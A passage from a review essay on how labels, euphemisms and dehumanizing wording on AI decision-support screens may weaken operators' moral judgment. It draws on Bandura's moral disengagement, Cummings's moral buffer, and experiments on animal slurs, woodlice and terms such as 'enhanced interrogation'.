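# How Labels and Interface Language in AI Decision Tools Shape Operators' Moral Judgment

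## What a decision screen says, and how its words could affect conscience

A decision-support tool is software that scores, ranks or describes cases, or recommends what to do about them, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and armies use such tools. The operator, the person who approves, rejects or carries out the tool's recommendations, often never meets the people affected and knows them only as words and numbers on a screen. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have argued that the words people use for a harmful act and its victims affect how readily they commit it. If that is true of operators, whoever writes the text on the screen has some influence on their conscience, and so do the language models that now draft summaries, reasons and reports for them. Conscience is a vague word, but three parts of it are fairly easy to observe: whether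 operators notice a harm, whether they feel responsible for it, and whether they are ready to question or refuse it.

Consider this invented screen from a benefits office:

> Case 4471. Category: non-compliant. Recommended action: optimise support package. Confidence 0.82. [Proceed]

Suppose that pressing the button cuts a claimant's monthly payment. The wording could matter in five places. The first is the name for the person, who appears as a case number and a category. Both are labels, meaning words, codes or scores that stand for a person, place or action. The second is the name for the act. "Optimise support package" is a euphemism, a mild term used in place of a more direct one such as "cut the payment". (The opposite is a dysphemism, a harsh term such as "strip of benefits".) The third is the description of the harm, which is missing. The screen doesn't show the size of the cut or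 what the claimant would have to go without. Psychologists would call this an abstract framing, one that leaves out the particular person, act or injury.

The phrase "recommended action" also leaves out the person who wrote the rule, the program that applied it and the operator who is about to carry it out. The figure of 0.82 is unclear too, since it could be the probability that the category is correct, the probability that the claimant will miss another appointment, or something else. The button is labelled "Proceed", a word people also click for routine tasks such as installing a printer driver.

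### Bandura's eight mechanisms

From the 1970s on, the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people do harm and still think well of themselves. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argues that people adopt moral standards as they grow up, watch their own conduct, and hold back from acts for which they would condemn themselves. But this restraint works only when something activates it, and people have many ways of keeping it inactive. Bandura calls keeping it inactive moral disengagement and describes eight mechanisms, which change how a person sees the act, their own part in it, its results, or the victim.

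Three of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement change how the act looks. Moral justification presents it as serving a worthy end, as when soldiers think of killing as the defence of their country. Advantageous comparison sets it beside something worse. Defenders of the Vietnam War, for example, played down the destruction by describing the intervention as a rescue from Communism. Euphemistic labeling gives the act a milder name. Bandura's examples include soldiers who "waste" people, bombers who are "servicing the target", and a nuclear industry that calls an explosion an "energetic disassembly". He also includes the agentless passive, which makes an act look like the work of nameless forces, and jargon borrowed from respectable trades, as when members of the Nixon administration called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan". The phrase "Optimise support package" works in similar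 ways, because it sounds like good management and has no subject.

Two mechanisms make a person's own role seem smaller. Displacement of responsibility attributes the decision to an authority, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, where volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Diffusion of responsibility spreads the decision across many people, through group decisions or by dividing the work into tasks that each seem harmless. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair at 126 executions and said, "I wasn't the executioner". The same guard used a euphemism for the work, "baby-sitting", so the mechanisms can evidently occur together.

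The mechanism that concerns results is disregard or distortion of consequences. People avoid looking at the harm, minimize it or dispute the evidence for it, which is easier when the suffering is out of sight. The remaining two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanization means seeing people as lacking human qualities, as when Greek torturers called their victims "worms". Bandura also lists bureaucratization and automation among the conditions that lead people to treat one another impersonally. Attribution of blame means holding victims responsible for what happens to them.

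Only euphemistic labeling depends entirely on wording. Dehumanization and blame depend largely on it, since a single noun or category can be enough, as when "non-compliant" assigns blame. The neglect of consequences depends on what the wording leaves out, because an operator can more easily ignore a harm that the screen doesn't mention. Justification and comparison also need words, but they require an argument, which fits in a paragraph from a language model but rarely in a label. Displacement and diffusion depend mainly on how an institution arranges authority and divides the work, and a sentence that names no agent can contribute to both but cannot create them.

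Bandura considers justification, euphemism and comparison together the most powerful set, because they can replace self-reproach with pride. Much of the evidence, however, consists of quotations from wars, scandals and press offices. These show that people who do harm often use soft words, but not that the words made anyone readier to do it, since people who have already decided to do harm have their own reasons to prefer mild terms. Experiments test the causal question more directly. In Bandura's 1975 study, for example, participants punished people more severely after hearing them described in animal terms.

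Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, also object to the theory itself. They argue that people who break a moral principle are often following another that they think matters more, and may feel torn while doing it. They point to research that treated people as disengaged if they agreed that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes, although the respondents may simply have believed this. In Dahl's research on dilemmas, adolescents and adults frequently expressed conflict about sacrificing one life to save five even when they judged it permissible. Similarly, a benefits officer who cuts a payment because the rules ought to apply equally to everyone, and then worries about it all evening, has not morally disengaged. How often operators approve harmful recommendations is therefore poor evidence about their conscience unless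 someone also asks them what they noticed and felt.

### The moral buffer and automation bias

Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this line of thought to computer interfaces. *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (2003) used the interface for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight with a mouse click, as a case study. Cummings warned that a "user-friendly" screen for a lethal weapon might weaken controllers' sense of responsibility and let them decide faster, with less thought. Her article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) dealt with highly autonomous weapons, which need a person only when the goal changes, and with swarms, where people are even further removed from the decision.

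Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives the fullest account of the moral buffer, which she describes as a form of psychological distancing that an interface creates and that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, which happens in a person. The buffer is an artifact or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes disengagement easier.

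Cummings argues that several features produce this distance. The most obvious is physical remoteness, since some of the missiles fly over 1,000 miles to their targets. She cites Milgram's finding that 35 per cent of participants refused to give the shocks when the victim was in a remote place, while 70 per cent refused when the victim was in sight. Video screens and thermal sights add what the military psychologist Dave Grossman calls mechanical distance. Users may also treat the computer as an independent agent, particularly when it acts with high authority and gives little feedback; airline pilots ask of their flight automation, "What is it doing?" They may also treat it as an authority, as in her example of APACHE, a hospital scoring system for judging when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but Cummings suggests that overworked staff could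 come to feel that the computer, not they, had decided to end life support.

An interface's tone also matters. Cummings reproduces a missile-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and argues that such a figure makes planning certain death feel more like a game. She considers the argument that a friendly screen relieves an already stressed planner, but rejects it because she thinks making the task more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress. In a draft of the article, Cummings adds that the likely user was a mid-career officer with authority to choose targets, so the distancing would affect someone who could have refused. She says little about wording, and her clearest remark on it is that the military term "distant punishment" is a euphemism that serves as a buffer.

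Cummings bases her argument for the moral buffer on design analysis. She writes that "the possibility exists", and she did not compare officers who planned with the dog to officers who planned without it. Still, the concern has lasted. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear that soldiers who can blame a decision aid will take less care. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an essay on autonomous weapons, says there is little research on how these weapons affect their users morally.

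Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, often occurs together with the moral buffer but is a separate problem. An operator with automation bias may care a great deal about the claimant but trust the tool too much, while one behind a moral buffer may know what the button does. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 participants acted on incorrect automated directives, although contrary evidence was available to them. In a later experiment by the same group, participants made fewer such errors when they had to justify their performance.

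Two recent studies come closer to measuring the buffer, though their results appear to conflict. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose from all six possible actions, or only four, two or one, and the last emergency ended in a crash whatever they chose. People with one selectable action felt less morally responsible than everyone else, while responsibility ratings did not differ among those with two, four or six. This result is consistent with a buffer, but also with people judging their responsibility accurately, because those with one option did have less control over the outcome and rated their own causal contribution lower.

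*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the idea that AI simply buffers people from responsibility. In four studies with 1,801 people, participants read about a bank's loan team that had made a harmful mistake of unclear origin, and divided the responsibility on a 100-point scale. They assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. This held even when participants had to imagine themselves as that human. The scenarios were imaginary and the researchers did not preregister the studies, but the result is compatible with the drone experiment if people take responsibility when they think the choice was theirs and shed it when the system leaves them only one thing to press. Neither the loan studies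 nor the drone experiment varied the wording, so they don't show whether "Proceed" and "Cut payment" would feel different.

### Labels that are false, loaded or incomplete

A label can be false, loaded or incomplete. Suppose the claimant in case 4471 attended every appointment, but a clerk misfiled the record. Then "non-compliant" is false, and an operator who relies on it makes a factual mistake. If she missed one appointment, the word may be accurate by the office's own definition, but it is loaded because it suggests defiance in a way that "missed one appointment" does not. If she missed it because she was in hospital, the label also omits the most important detail, as would a more neutral word.

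These faults call for different experiments. An experiment with a false label tests whether operators check the label, which is close to a test of automation bias. A label that omits something changes what operators know, so their decisions may differ for reasons unrelated to their feelings. The cleanest test of wording compares an accurate but loaded label with a plain equivalent and keeps every other fact the same. In practice, many labels have more than one fault. For example, "optimise support package" is arguably loaded, incomplete and, for a claimant who loses money, false.

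### Three explanations of a label effect

Suppose an experiment finds that operators approve more cuts for claimants labelled "non-compliant" than for claimants described as having "missed one appointment". That result could have at least three explanations.

The label may inform operators about the claimant. They could reasonably infer from "non-compliant" that a caseworker has investigated and that the claimant ignored warnings. Their conscience is then working normally on the facts they think they have, and if those facts are wrong, the fault lies mostly with whoever supplied the label. Or the label may give operators permission, because they take it as a sign that the office approves of the cut and that colleagues would do the same. They might believe nothing new about the claimant and feel as sorry for her as before. Finally, the label may distance operators from the claimant. They know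 the facts and have no particular view of what the office wants, but they hesitate less because a category arouses less feeling than a person does. This explanation is closest to Cummings's buffer and to Bandura's account of dehumanization.

Economic games provide fairly clean evidence that the word for an action can make people more or less willing to choose it. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) gave 567 people a choice between keeping 50 cents and letting a stranger have it. Only the word for the action changed; the amounts stayed the same, and participants had to pass a test of whether they understood them. When the word for keeping the money was "steal", 29.5 per cent gave it up. When the word for giving it up was "boost", 5.0 per cent did. A separate group of 221 people rated the words as right or wrong, and the ratings predicted the choices. Because participants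 knew the payoffs, the words are very unlikely to have affected their choices by conveying information about them. Most of the effect came from "steal", which differed reliably from every other word, whereas "take", "demand", "give" and "donate" did not differ reliably from one another. A harsh word may therefore restrain people more than an ordinary mild word frees them, at least when 50 cents is at stake.

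Experiments with other games point the same way, with some qualifications. According to the review *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Krupka and Weber asked players how socially appropriate others would think each choice, and found that a shift in these ratings accounted for the difference between a "give" and a "take" version of a money-sharing game. Several later studies, which Capraro and Vanzo list, found no such difference. Capraro and Vanzo also describe a game in which players could reject an unfair offer at a cost to both sides. Players rejected less often when the option was called "payoff reduction" than when it was called "costly punishment", perhaps because "punishment" implies a justification, while "payoff reduction" describes what happens to the other person. Plain or bureaucratic language therefore does not always make it easier to harm someone.

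The name given to the prisoner's dilemma is an example of wording that informs. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Players cooperate more when the experimenter calls it the "Community Game" than when it is called the "Wall Street Game". Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2012 that such effects vanish when the players move one after the other, which suggests that the name works by changing what each player expects the other to do.

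The same logic can distinguish between the explanations of the effect in operators. Under each explanation, a different change should shrink the effect, and a different measurement should vary with the effect.

| If the label | The effect should shrink when | And the label should also change |
|---|---|---|
| informs | operators have the full facts of the case before they see it | what operators believe about the case |
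| permits | the office states credibly that it has no preference between the options | what operators think colleagues and superiors would approve |
| distances | operators see or hear the person, with no new facts relevant to the decision | distress, attention to the person, memory of the person |

These tests overlap because a photograph or voice conveys information as well as feeling, and a full case file may make the claimant seem more real as well as supply facts. A stricter design would give all operators the complete file, then tell them that a coin toss had decided which of two accurate words would appear on their screen. Operators could then infer nothing from the word about the claimant or what the office wants. If those who saw the loaded word still approved more cuts, and also remembered less about the claimant or felt less distress, distance would be the best explanation. An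 experiment that records only the final decision cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because each predicts more approvals.

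## Calling the victims of electric shocks animals

A dehumanizing label presents people as animals, objects or data, or otherwise denies them human qualities. In 1975, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson published an experiment on how such a label affects people who have the power to punish. Students overheard a remark about some strangers and then decided how strong an electric shock to give them. The experiment recorded what the students did, whereas most later studies ask people what they would support.

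### The overheard remark

According to Webber's (2014) doctoral thesis in psychology, *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, the students in the experiment believed they were helping with research on whether shocks used as punishment affect decision making. Before the task, the researchers left a microphone on, apparently by accident, and the students overheard them talking about the people the students were about to punish. Some heard that these people were perceptive and understanding, others heard that they were "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about their character.

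The students then supervised these people, supposedly a group from another college, as they worked on problems. On ten occasions the group performed badly, and the supervisors chose how strong a shock to give. Some supervisors chose individually and others as a team. Nobody actually received a shock, but the supervisors did not know that.

Participants punished the "rotten bunch" most severely, the "perceptive" group least, and the group without a description somewhere in between. They also gave stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility, and Bandura reports that the animal remark and shared responsibility together raised the punishment greatly. His graphs plot the level of punishment for each description and for shared and individual responsibility, but his account doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the differences are.

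According to the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo (2004), in *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil*, the three groups received much the same shock on the first occasion, and the differences between them then grew. Zimbardo infers that the students found punishment increasingly pleasurable, but he mentions no measure of pleasure. A second experiment by Bandura's team suggests another explanation. Punishment reliably improved performance in one version of the task and usually failed in another. When it failed, supervisors sharply increased the shocks to the people they had heard described as animals. Bandura interprets this to mean that they took each failure as further proof that these people were to blame. If so, the remark affected how supervisors understood every later mistake. Even when punishment worked, supervisors could not bring themselves to be harsh to the "perceptive"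 group, although they had no other means of correcting them.

Bandura also reports that supervisors who had sole responsibility for people described in human terms rarely made excuses for their conduct, and all of them disapproved of the punishment. Those who had jointly punished the "rotten bunch" often justified it, and supervisors who made excuses were harsher than those who disapproved. This may be evidence of a weakened conscience, but the excuses could also be a result of the harshness, because someone who has just given a stranger strong shocks has more to justify than someone who has given weak ones.

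Zimbardo concludes that a single word, "animals", was enough to make intelligent students treat others as if they deserved harm. That is too strong, because the remark the students heard also contained "rotten", which condemns people without comparing them to anything. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) raises the related objection that the difference might come from the compliments the comparison group heard. Students who heard no description also gave milder shocks than those who heard the insult, which partly answers this objection but doesn't separate the effect of "animalistic" from that of "rotten".

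A replication could have settled some of this, but Webber wrote in 2014 that no study published since 1975 had combined an experiment with a measure of immoral behaviour. If so, no direct replication had been published by then. Researchers had mostly relied on questionnaires. In one such study, prison guards who carried out executions showed more moral disengagement than guards who had no contact with condemned prisoners. Webber points out that this does not show whether the guards dehumanized prisoners before their first execution or afterwards, to cope with having carried it out.

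### Less human, or only worse?

Enock and Over tested what animal words do when the rest of a description stays roughly the same. In each of two preregistered experiments, 208 British adults read voters' comments about two invented parties in a southern European election. Each party received ten comments, seven of them hostile. For one party, the hostile comments also contained an animal word: apes, cockroaches, dogs, pigs, rats, snakes or vermin. For example, one voter hoped not to live under the party's government, and the animal version of the comment also called its members cockroaches. The researchers rotated the parties, the sentences and the order so none of these could explain the result.

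Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to sign a petition to dissolve the party or to protest against it, and how severe the limits on its funding and social media use should be. The ratings averaged 58.2 for the party described with animal words and 47.3 for the other. In the second experiment, the averages were 50.6 and 42.0. Adding a few words to an already negative description therefore had moderate effects, of 0.52 and 0.41 standard deviations.

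Participants had also rated how well 20 traits described the typical party member. People consider half of these traits uniquely human, such as "cultured" and "corrupt", and think other animals share the rest, such as "calm" and "stupid". Both halves contained good and bad traits. Ratings of the uniquely human traits showed no significant change overall, though they should have fallen if the slurs had made party members seem less human. Instead, ratings of good traits of both kinds fell and ratings of bad traits of both kinds rose.

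Participants' support for harm followed the same pattern. The more the slurs lowered a participant's ratings of the good traits, the more they raised that participant's support for harm, and this relationship accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. Changes in ratings of the bad traits accounted for about 48 per cent, and changes in ratings of uniquely human or shared traits accounted for almost none. The second experiment used emotions instead of traits. Desirable emotions accounted for 31 per cent of the variation and undesirable emotions for 40 per cent, while humanness again accounted for almost none.

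Enock and Over conclude that animal slurs increase harm by making people seem undesirable, and that readers still think of them as human. The finding that slurs increase harm is well supported, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers manipulated the slurs and not the opinions that supposedly connect them to harm. Thinking that a party's members are corrupt is also very close to thinking that someone should restrict its funding, so a strong correlation between the two isn't surprising. The harms were also mild and directed at fictional parties.

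The word "human" raises a further difficulty. Enock and Over's humanness score averages ratings of traits like civility with ratings of traits like corruption, because they hold that only people can be civil or corrupt. The slurs lowered the first set of ratings and raised the second, so the average could hardly change. Averaging the two is a sensible way to separate humanness from general approval, but some people who call others subhuman may mean that those others lack the good human qualities. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, give the example of committed Nazis, who recognized that Jews belonged to the human species but believed that they lacked the moral qualities of true humanity. In that sense of the word, a fall in perceived civility is a form of dehumanization. Enock and Over could reply that this makes dehumanization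 hard to distinguish from a very low opinion of someone.

### Whether dehumanization causes violence

Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham criticized the usual account on different grounds, reporting in 2017 that dehumanizing victims makes people more willing to harm them for gain, but not more willing to commit violence that they think the victims deserve. Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* defines dehumanization as coming to believe that a person cannot think, feel, act intentionally, or experience right and wrong. This belief may be convenient for someone robbing a stranger, but it does not help someone who wants to punish a stranger because, as Landry and colleagues summarize the argument, people who commit violence for moral reasons want the victim to understand and feel the suffering.

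The 1975 result is slightly puzzling on this account, because the animal remark increased shocks that were a punishment for poor performance, which is closer to deserved harm than to harm for gain. The word "rotten" may explain the increase. If the remark worked mainly by making the problem solvers seem blameworthy, the supervisors punished them more because they still saw them as people who could have done better.

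The distinction could also matter for decision tools, although nobody in these studies used one. A case number might make it easier for a benefits officer to cut a payment to meet a savings target, because the officer may not think about the claimant going hungry. The category "non-compliant" might make the same cut seem fair, but only if the officer thinks of the claimant as someone capable of complying. A screen that shows both could therefore encourage two different attitudes to the same claimant.

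Landry and colleagues defend the older view that dehumanization is a cause of violence in its own right. They accept that it often occurs together with intense dislike, and that earlier attempts to separate the two were inadequate. Researchers typically measured dislike by asking people how warm or cold they felt towards a group, which does not capture hatred or the belief that its members have bad characters. Answers to a question about the group's humanity could therefore reflect those attitudes instead. Many of these studies used the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human. Participants use it to rate how "evolved" a group is, and someone who simply despises the group might choose an early silhouette to insult it.

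To deal with this, Landry and colleagues used three methods:

- a meta-analysis of earlier research (120 studies with 128,022 participants), to see whether dehumanization and dislike each predict support for violence when the other is taken into account;
- new surveys of 3,773 people about four violent conflicts (one in India, one in the United States, one between Russia and Ukraine, and one between Israelis and Palestinians), with better measures of dislike and questions about whether people meant their answers literally;
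- an experiment with 753 Americans, designed to isolate the effect of dehumanization.

They conclude that dehumanization is distinct from dislike, that people often mean it literally, and that it is particularly strongly linked to support for violence and can increase it. In reply to Rai and colleagues, they argue that seeing people as less than human can make them appear permanently dangerous and incapable of change, so that violence against them may seem morally necessary. A person can believe this and still want the victims to suffer.

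The meta-analysis and the surveys are large, but they mostly describe beliefs that people already hold. Only the experiment directly tests cause and effect, and like the surveys, it measured support for violence rather than violence itself. Still, Landry and colleagues studied support for severe physical harm and killing in real conflicts, which is much closer to Bandura's concern than a petition against an imaginary party is.

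The two sets of results conflict less than the articles' titles suggest. A few slurs about an unfamiliar party may change only how bad its members seem, while people who have lived through years of conflict may come to believe literally that their enemies are less than human. Webber similarly argues that Nazi propaganda worked because Germans encountered it constantly over a long period. Repeated exposure could also affect anyone who sees the same category on a screen hundreds of times a month, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

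Enock and Over's result is probably the more useful of the two for designing decision tools. If a word does harm by making someone seem undesirable, any condemning word could do the same, including one that applies only to humans, and banning animal metaphors would leave most of the problem in place. If the harm depended instead on denying people's humanity, ordinary categories might be fairly safe, because software for courts or welfare offices is unlikely to call anyone a cockroach.

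### Names and numbers for woodlice

Webber wanted to observe killing but could not use human victims, and so used woodlice. Students at the University of Alberta came to a laboratory where ten woodlice sat in small plastic cups beside a converted coffee grinder. The cups bore either names, such as Ethan, Madison and Speckles, or the numbers 1 to 10. After reading a page of scientific information and watching a demonstration, the students could either grind up the woodlice or do a reading assignment for the same course credit. No woodlice died, because the chute did not lead into the grinder. The students heard the blades chopping polystyrene.

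Of the students who saw numbers, 72.5 per cent agreed to kill, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw names. The effect appeared in both men (94.1 against 76.5 per cent) and women (56.5 against 28.6 per cent), although with only 78 participants these percentages are imprecise. The experimenter didn't mention the labels or know which set each student had seen. This study isolates the effect of wording better than the one with the overheard remark, because a number on a cup isn't an insult and gives no facts about the woodlouse.

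Webber proposes that names made it harder for students to justify the killing. Students who saw numbers agreed more with statements such as that exterminating insects is sometimes right, averaging 4.50 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.84 for those who saw names. But students answered these questions after making their decision, and those who agreed to kill answered after operating the grinder, so they may have been defending a choice they had already made. The labels had no detectable effect on how human the woodlice seemed, or on how guilty the students who went ahead felt. Webber suggests that the students most likely to feel guilty had already chosen the reading assignment.

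The experiment had no unmarked cups for comparison, so it can't show whether the numbers made killing easier or the names made it harder. If the names had the effect, they did so by restraining people, as the word "steal" did in Capraro and Vanzo's money game.

In a second experiment, Webber changed the information page instead of the cups. One version was the scientific text, and the other described woodlice as animals with personalities, human emotions and lifelong partners, with illustrations of cartoon characters from the film *A Bug's Life*. This time the students had to choose how many of 12 woodlice to kill. They killed an average of 2.00 after the scientific text and 1.00 after the humanizing one. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .054), the sample was only 35, and Webber had excluded two people who killed all 12. The experiment is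 also a weaker test of wording, because a student who believes that woodlice form lifelong bonds has a factual reason to spare them.

The third experiment, with 40 students, used the cups again but replaced the simple numbers with codes such as 1A0042. Webber reports that students killed more woodlice identified by codes than by names and felt less guilty. They also found the killing easier to justify (4.32 against 3.13), though they again answered after the killing. The codes closely resemble the case numbers on an administrative screen. It is unclear whether they would affect a decision about a person, since most of the students presumably killed insects at home without much thought.

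In a similar experiment, Zimbardo labeled the punishers instead of the victims, replacing their names with numbers. Young women whose names and faces he concealed gave two other women twice as much shock as those who kept their own names. Because he also hid their faces, the numbers alone may not explain the result. But operators are often anonymous too, and signing a decision as "User 12" could reduce their sense of responsibility, whatever the screen calls the claimant.

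### From an overheard remark to a printed category

The students in Bandura's experiment could have taken the remark as information about the problem solvers and as permission to treat them harshly, and it could also have distanced the students from the people they punished. The students knew almost nothing else about the problem solvers, and the researchers sounded as if they had met them. A student could reasonably have concluded that a "rotten bunch" was not trying very hard and needed a stronger shock. The remark also showed that a member of staff was comfortable expressing contempt for these people to a colleague, which suggested that nobody in the laboratory would object to harsh treatment. The students seemed to overhear the remark by accident, so they had little reason to think it was said for their benefit.

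Bandura's own explanation is closest to distance. If distance alone explained the results, the supervisors would probably have given stronger shocks from the start. The gradual increase in shock strength fits better with information, since the remark gave them a way to interpret each new mistake, and with permission, since they discovered as they went on that nobody stopped them. This evidence isn't decisive, because most people would start cautiously with a shock machine whatever they felt. It would be useful to test whether the effect shrinks when a passing student makes the remark instead of a researcher. If it did, permission would be part of the explanation.

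Distance is a more plausible explanation in the woodlice study, because the labels conveyed little else. But a student who saw a cup marked "Speckles" might still have inferred that someone in the laboratory was fond of the woodlouse and would be sorry to lose it.

The 1975 experiment resembles work with a decision-support tool in some ways. The supervisors knew the people they punished mainly from a short description and a record of performance, they chose from a graded set of penalties, and some of them shared the responsibility. Software could have a stronger effect than the researchers' gossip, because a category on a screen looks like a finding. It may have an official definition and a score beside it, so operators have more reason to believe it and to assume that their employer endorses it. But the words used in software are usually much milder, and "non-compliant" is unlikely to arouse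 the contempt that "rotten" does. Operators also have training and rules to follow, and may have to defend a decision later, whereas Bandura's and Webber's participants were students in a laboratory and Enock and Over's were volunteers recruited online.

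## Torture or "enhanced interrogation": renaming the act

A decision tool names actions as well as people, and the operator often presses a button labeled with the action's name. Under President George W. Bush, the US government used the phrase "enhanced interrogation" for methods that critics called torture. Psychologists have since used these and many other pairs of terms to test whether a milder name makes an act easier to accept. Nearly all their participants judged what somebody else had done. The main exception is Capraro and Vanzo's money game, in which players chose the act themselves but could cost a stranger only 50 cents.

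### Slaughterhouses and meat processing plants

Walker, Turpin and colleagues showed 1,906 US residents short statements about what a fictional person had done. They first published these experiments in *Cognition* in 2021 and report them in *Controlling the narrative* (2022). In one example, given in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), Emily works at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse". Other pairs of terms were "neutralizing" and "killing", and "enhanced interrogation" and "torture".

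In the first two of the four studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and how true and how deceptive the statement was, and they judged whether it was, strictly speaking, a lie. Participants in the third study judged the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the fourth, some participants also read the facts of the event before rating the action, while others saw only the statement.

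Participants approved of actions more when the statement used the mild term. Reading the facts reduced this difference but did not remove it. The abstract does not give the size of the difference or how much the facts reduced it, so it is hard to say how much the effect would matter in practice.

The fourth study is still useful because a mild name that affects judgment only by changing what people think happened should have no effect once they know the facts. Part of the effect seems to come from people filling gaps in what they know. For example, a reader who learns only that a soldier "neutralized" someone may imagine a capture. The rest of the effect needs another explanation, unless the detailed descriptions also left gaps.

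Participants also considered both kinds of statement largely truthful and easy to tell apart from lies. They judged people who used either kind more trustworthy and moral than liars. A speaker can therefore sway opinion this way with little damage to their reputation. In a benefits office, claimants might rarely complain about the mild words. A claimant who attended every appointment can show that "non-compliant" is false, but would find it much harder to disprove "optimise".

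Walker's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, extended the work with eight experiments on 4,828 people and applied it to party politics. One example was a plan to "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting", which liberals might describe as expanding voting rights and conservatives as reducing election security. Participants rated speakers who used their own side's wording as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used the plain description. They thought badly of speakers who used the other side's wording. When Democrats and Republicans each read their own side's version, they also disagreed more about the policies.

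Offices also have their own vocabularies, though Walker did not study workplaces. If the same thing happens there, staff may find the office's usual term more honest than a plain one, and may think less of a colleague who uses the terms of a claimants' group.

### Torture under four names

In five experiments with 3,179 participants, Ohio University psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski changed the name of an act but kept its description the same (Ohio University, 2019). In the first, 293 people read an article about the treatment of terrorism suspects, with either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation" in the headline. They answered five questions about their attitudes, and the researchers then asked whether they would sign a petition to make the practices less severe. The next two experiments, with 297 and 316 people, added ratings of how severe the practices were and how distressed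 the participants felt. The fourth used a nationally representative sample of 1,050.

In all five experiments, people opposed the practices more when the researchers called them torture, and they were also more willing to sign the petition. Both liberals and conservatives showed the effect, though it was slightly stronger among conservatives, according to the abstract reproduced by Ohio Forum. The abstract attributes the difference to people who read "torture" thinking the practices more severe and feeling more distress and more concern for the suspect. If a mild name distances people from the act, it should reduce that distress and concern. But participants reported their feelings and attitudes in the same session, so some may have described the practices as distressing because they opposed them.

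The fifth experiment, with 1,223 people, is the most informative for anyone choosing a word. It added the names "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation", and both had much the same effect as "enhanced interrogation". The adjective hardly mattered, even when it was unfavourable. The word "torture" did change people's attitudes, just as "steal" stood out from the other verbs in the money game.

If this holds more widely, replacing "optimise support package" with a neutral label such as "adjust support package" may achieve very little. A label that condemns the act would probably have more effect, but it would also give operators a verdict they are supposed to reach independently. "Torture" is also the name of a crime, so in a headline it conveys both a tone and the information that somebody considers the practices illegal.

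In opinion surveys, a concrete name does not always arouse more opposition than a general one. *Whose Rights?*, by Brooks and Manza, reports a 2010 survey in which waterboarding had a support score of 0.45 and torture only 0.34, although waterboarding is a form of torture. Perhaps a technical term like "waterboarding" can be specific without making people picture the injury, because it refers to the equipment and leaves out the near-drowning. However, Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and Peter Miller, quoted in The American Conservative's *Torture and Public Opinion*, found that support was far lower when pollsters asked about specific techniques. In their figures, 81 per cent of Americans opposed electric shocks, 84 to 89 per cent opposed sexual humiliation, and 58 to 81 per cent opposed waterboarding.

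### Bribery, fraud and a label that people had translated

People who review a decision afterwards also read the words used to describe it. Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, tested how mild names affect judgments of bribery and fraud. (In practice, companies sometimes call a bribe a "facilitation payment".) Across studies with 3,081 participants in total, people considered the same wrongdoing less severe under a mild name than under a direct one, and were therefore less inclined to punish it.

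Stanley and Neck then tried to undo the effect by openly converting the mild label into the direct one. Judgments became harsher, but not as harsh as those of people who had seen the direct name from the start. Stanley and Neck conclude that people did not adjust their judgments enough. Participants may also have taken the original mild word as a sign that the offence was a minor one of its kind. In either case, a glossary explaining "optimise support package" would probably not cancel the phrase's effect.

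The punishment result is indirectly relevant to operators. An operator deciding whether to approve a doubtful payment may think about how an auditor would react, and has less to fear if the official name makes auditors more lenient. This effect on operators is an inference, because Stanley and Neck measured only the judgments of third parties.

*‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* describes an experiment with six scenarios about corporate social responsibility, some ethical and some unethical. Participants judged unethical practices significantly less unethical when euphemisms described them, and most of the euphemisms also made people less willing to say they would sign a petition against the practice. The effect held even for respondents who regarded companies as hypocritical, which suggests that distrusting an organization may not lead people to discount its mild words.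 The euphemisms also improved judgments of ethical actions, so their influence is apparently not limited to hiding something bad.

### One choice under six verbs

Capraro and Vanzo's participants had to act, in a version of the dictator game, which economists use as a standard measure of altruism. One player, the "dictator", decides how much of a sum of money to give a second, usually anonymous, player. The second player has no say and cannot retaliate, so a dictator who cares only about money keeps everything.

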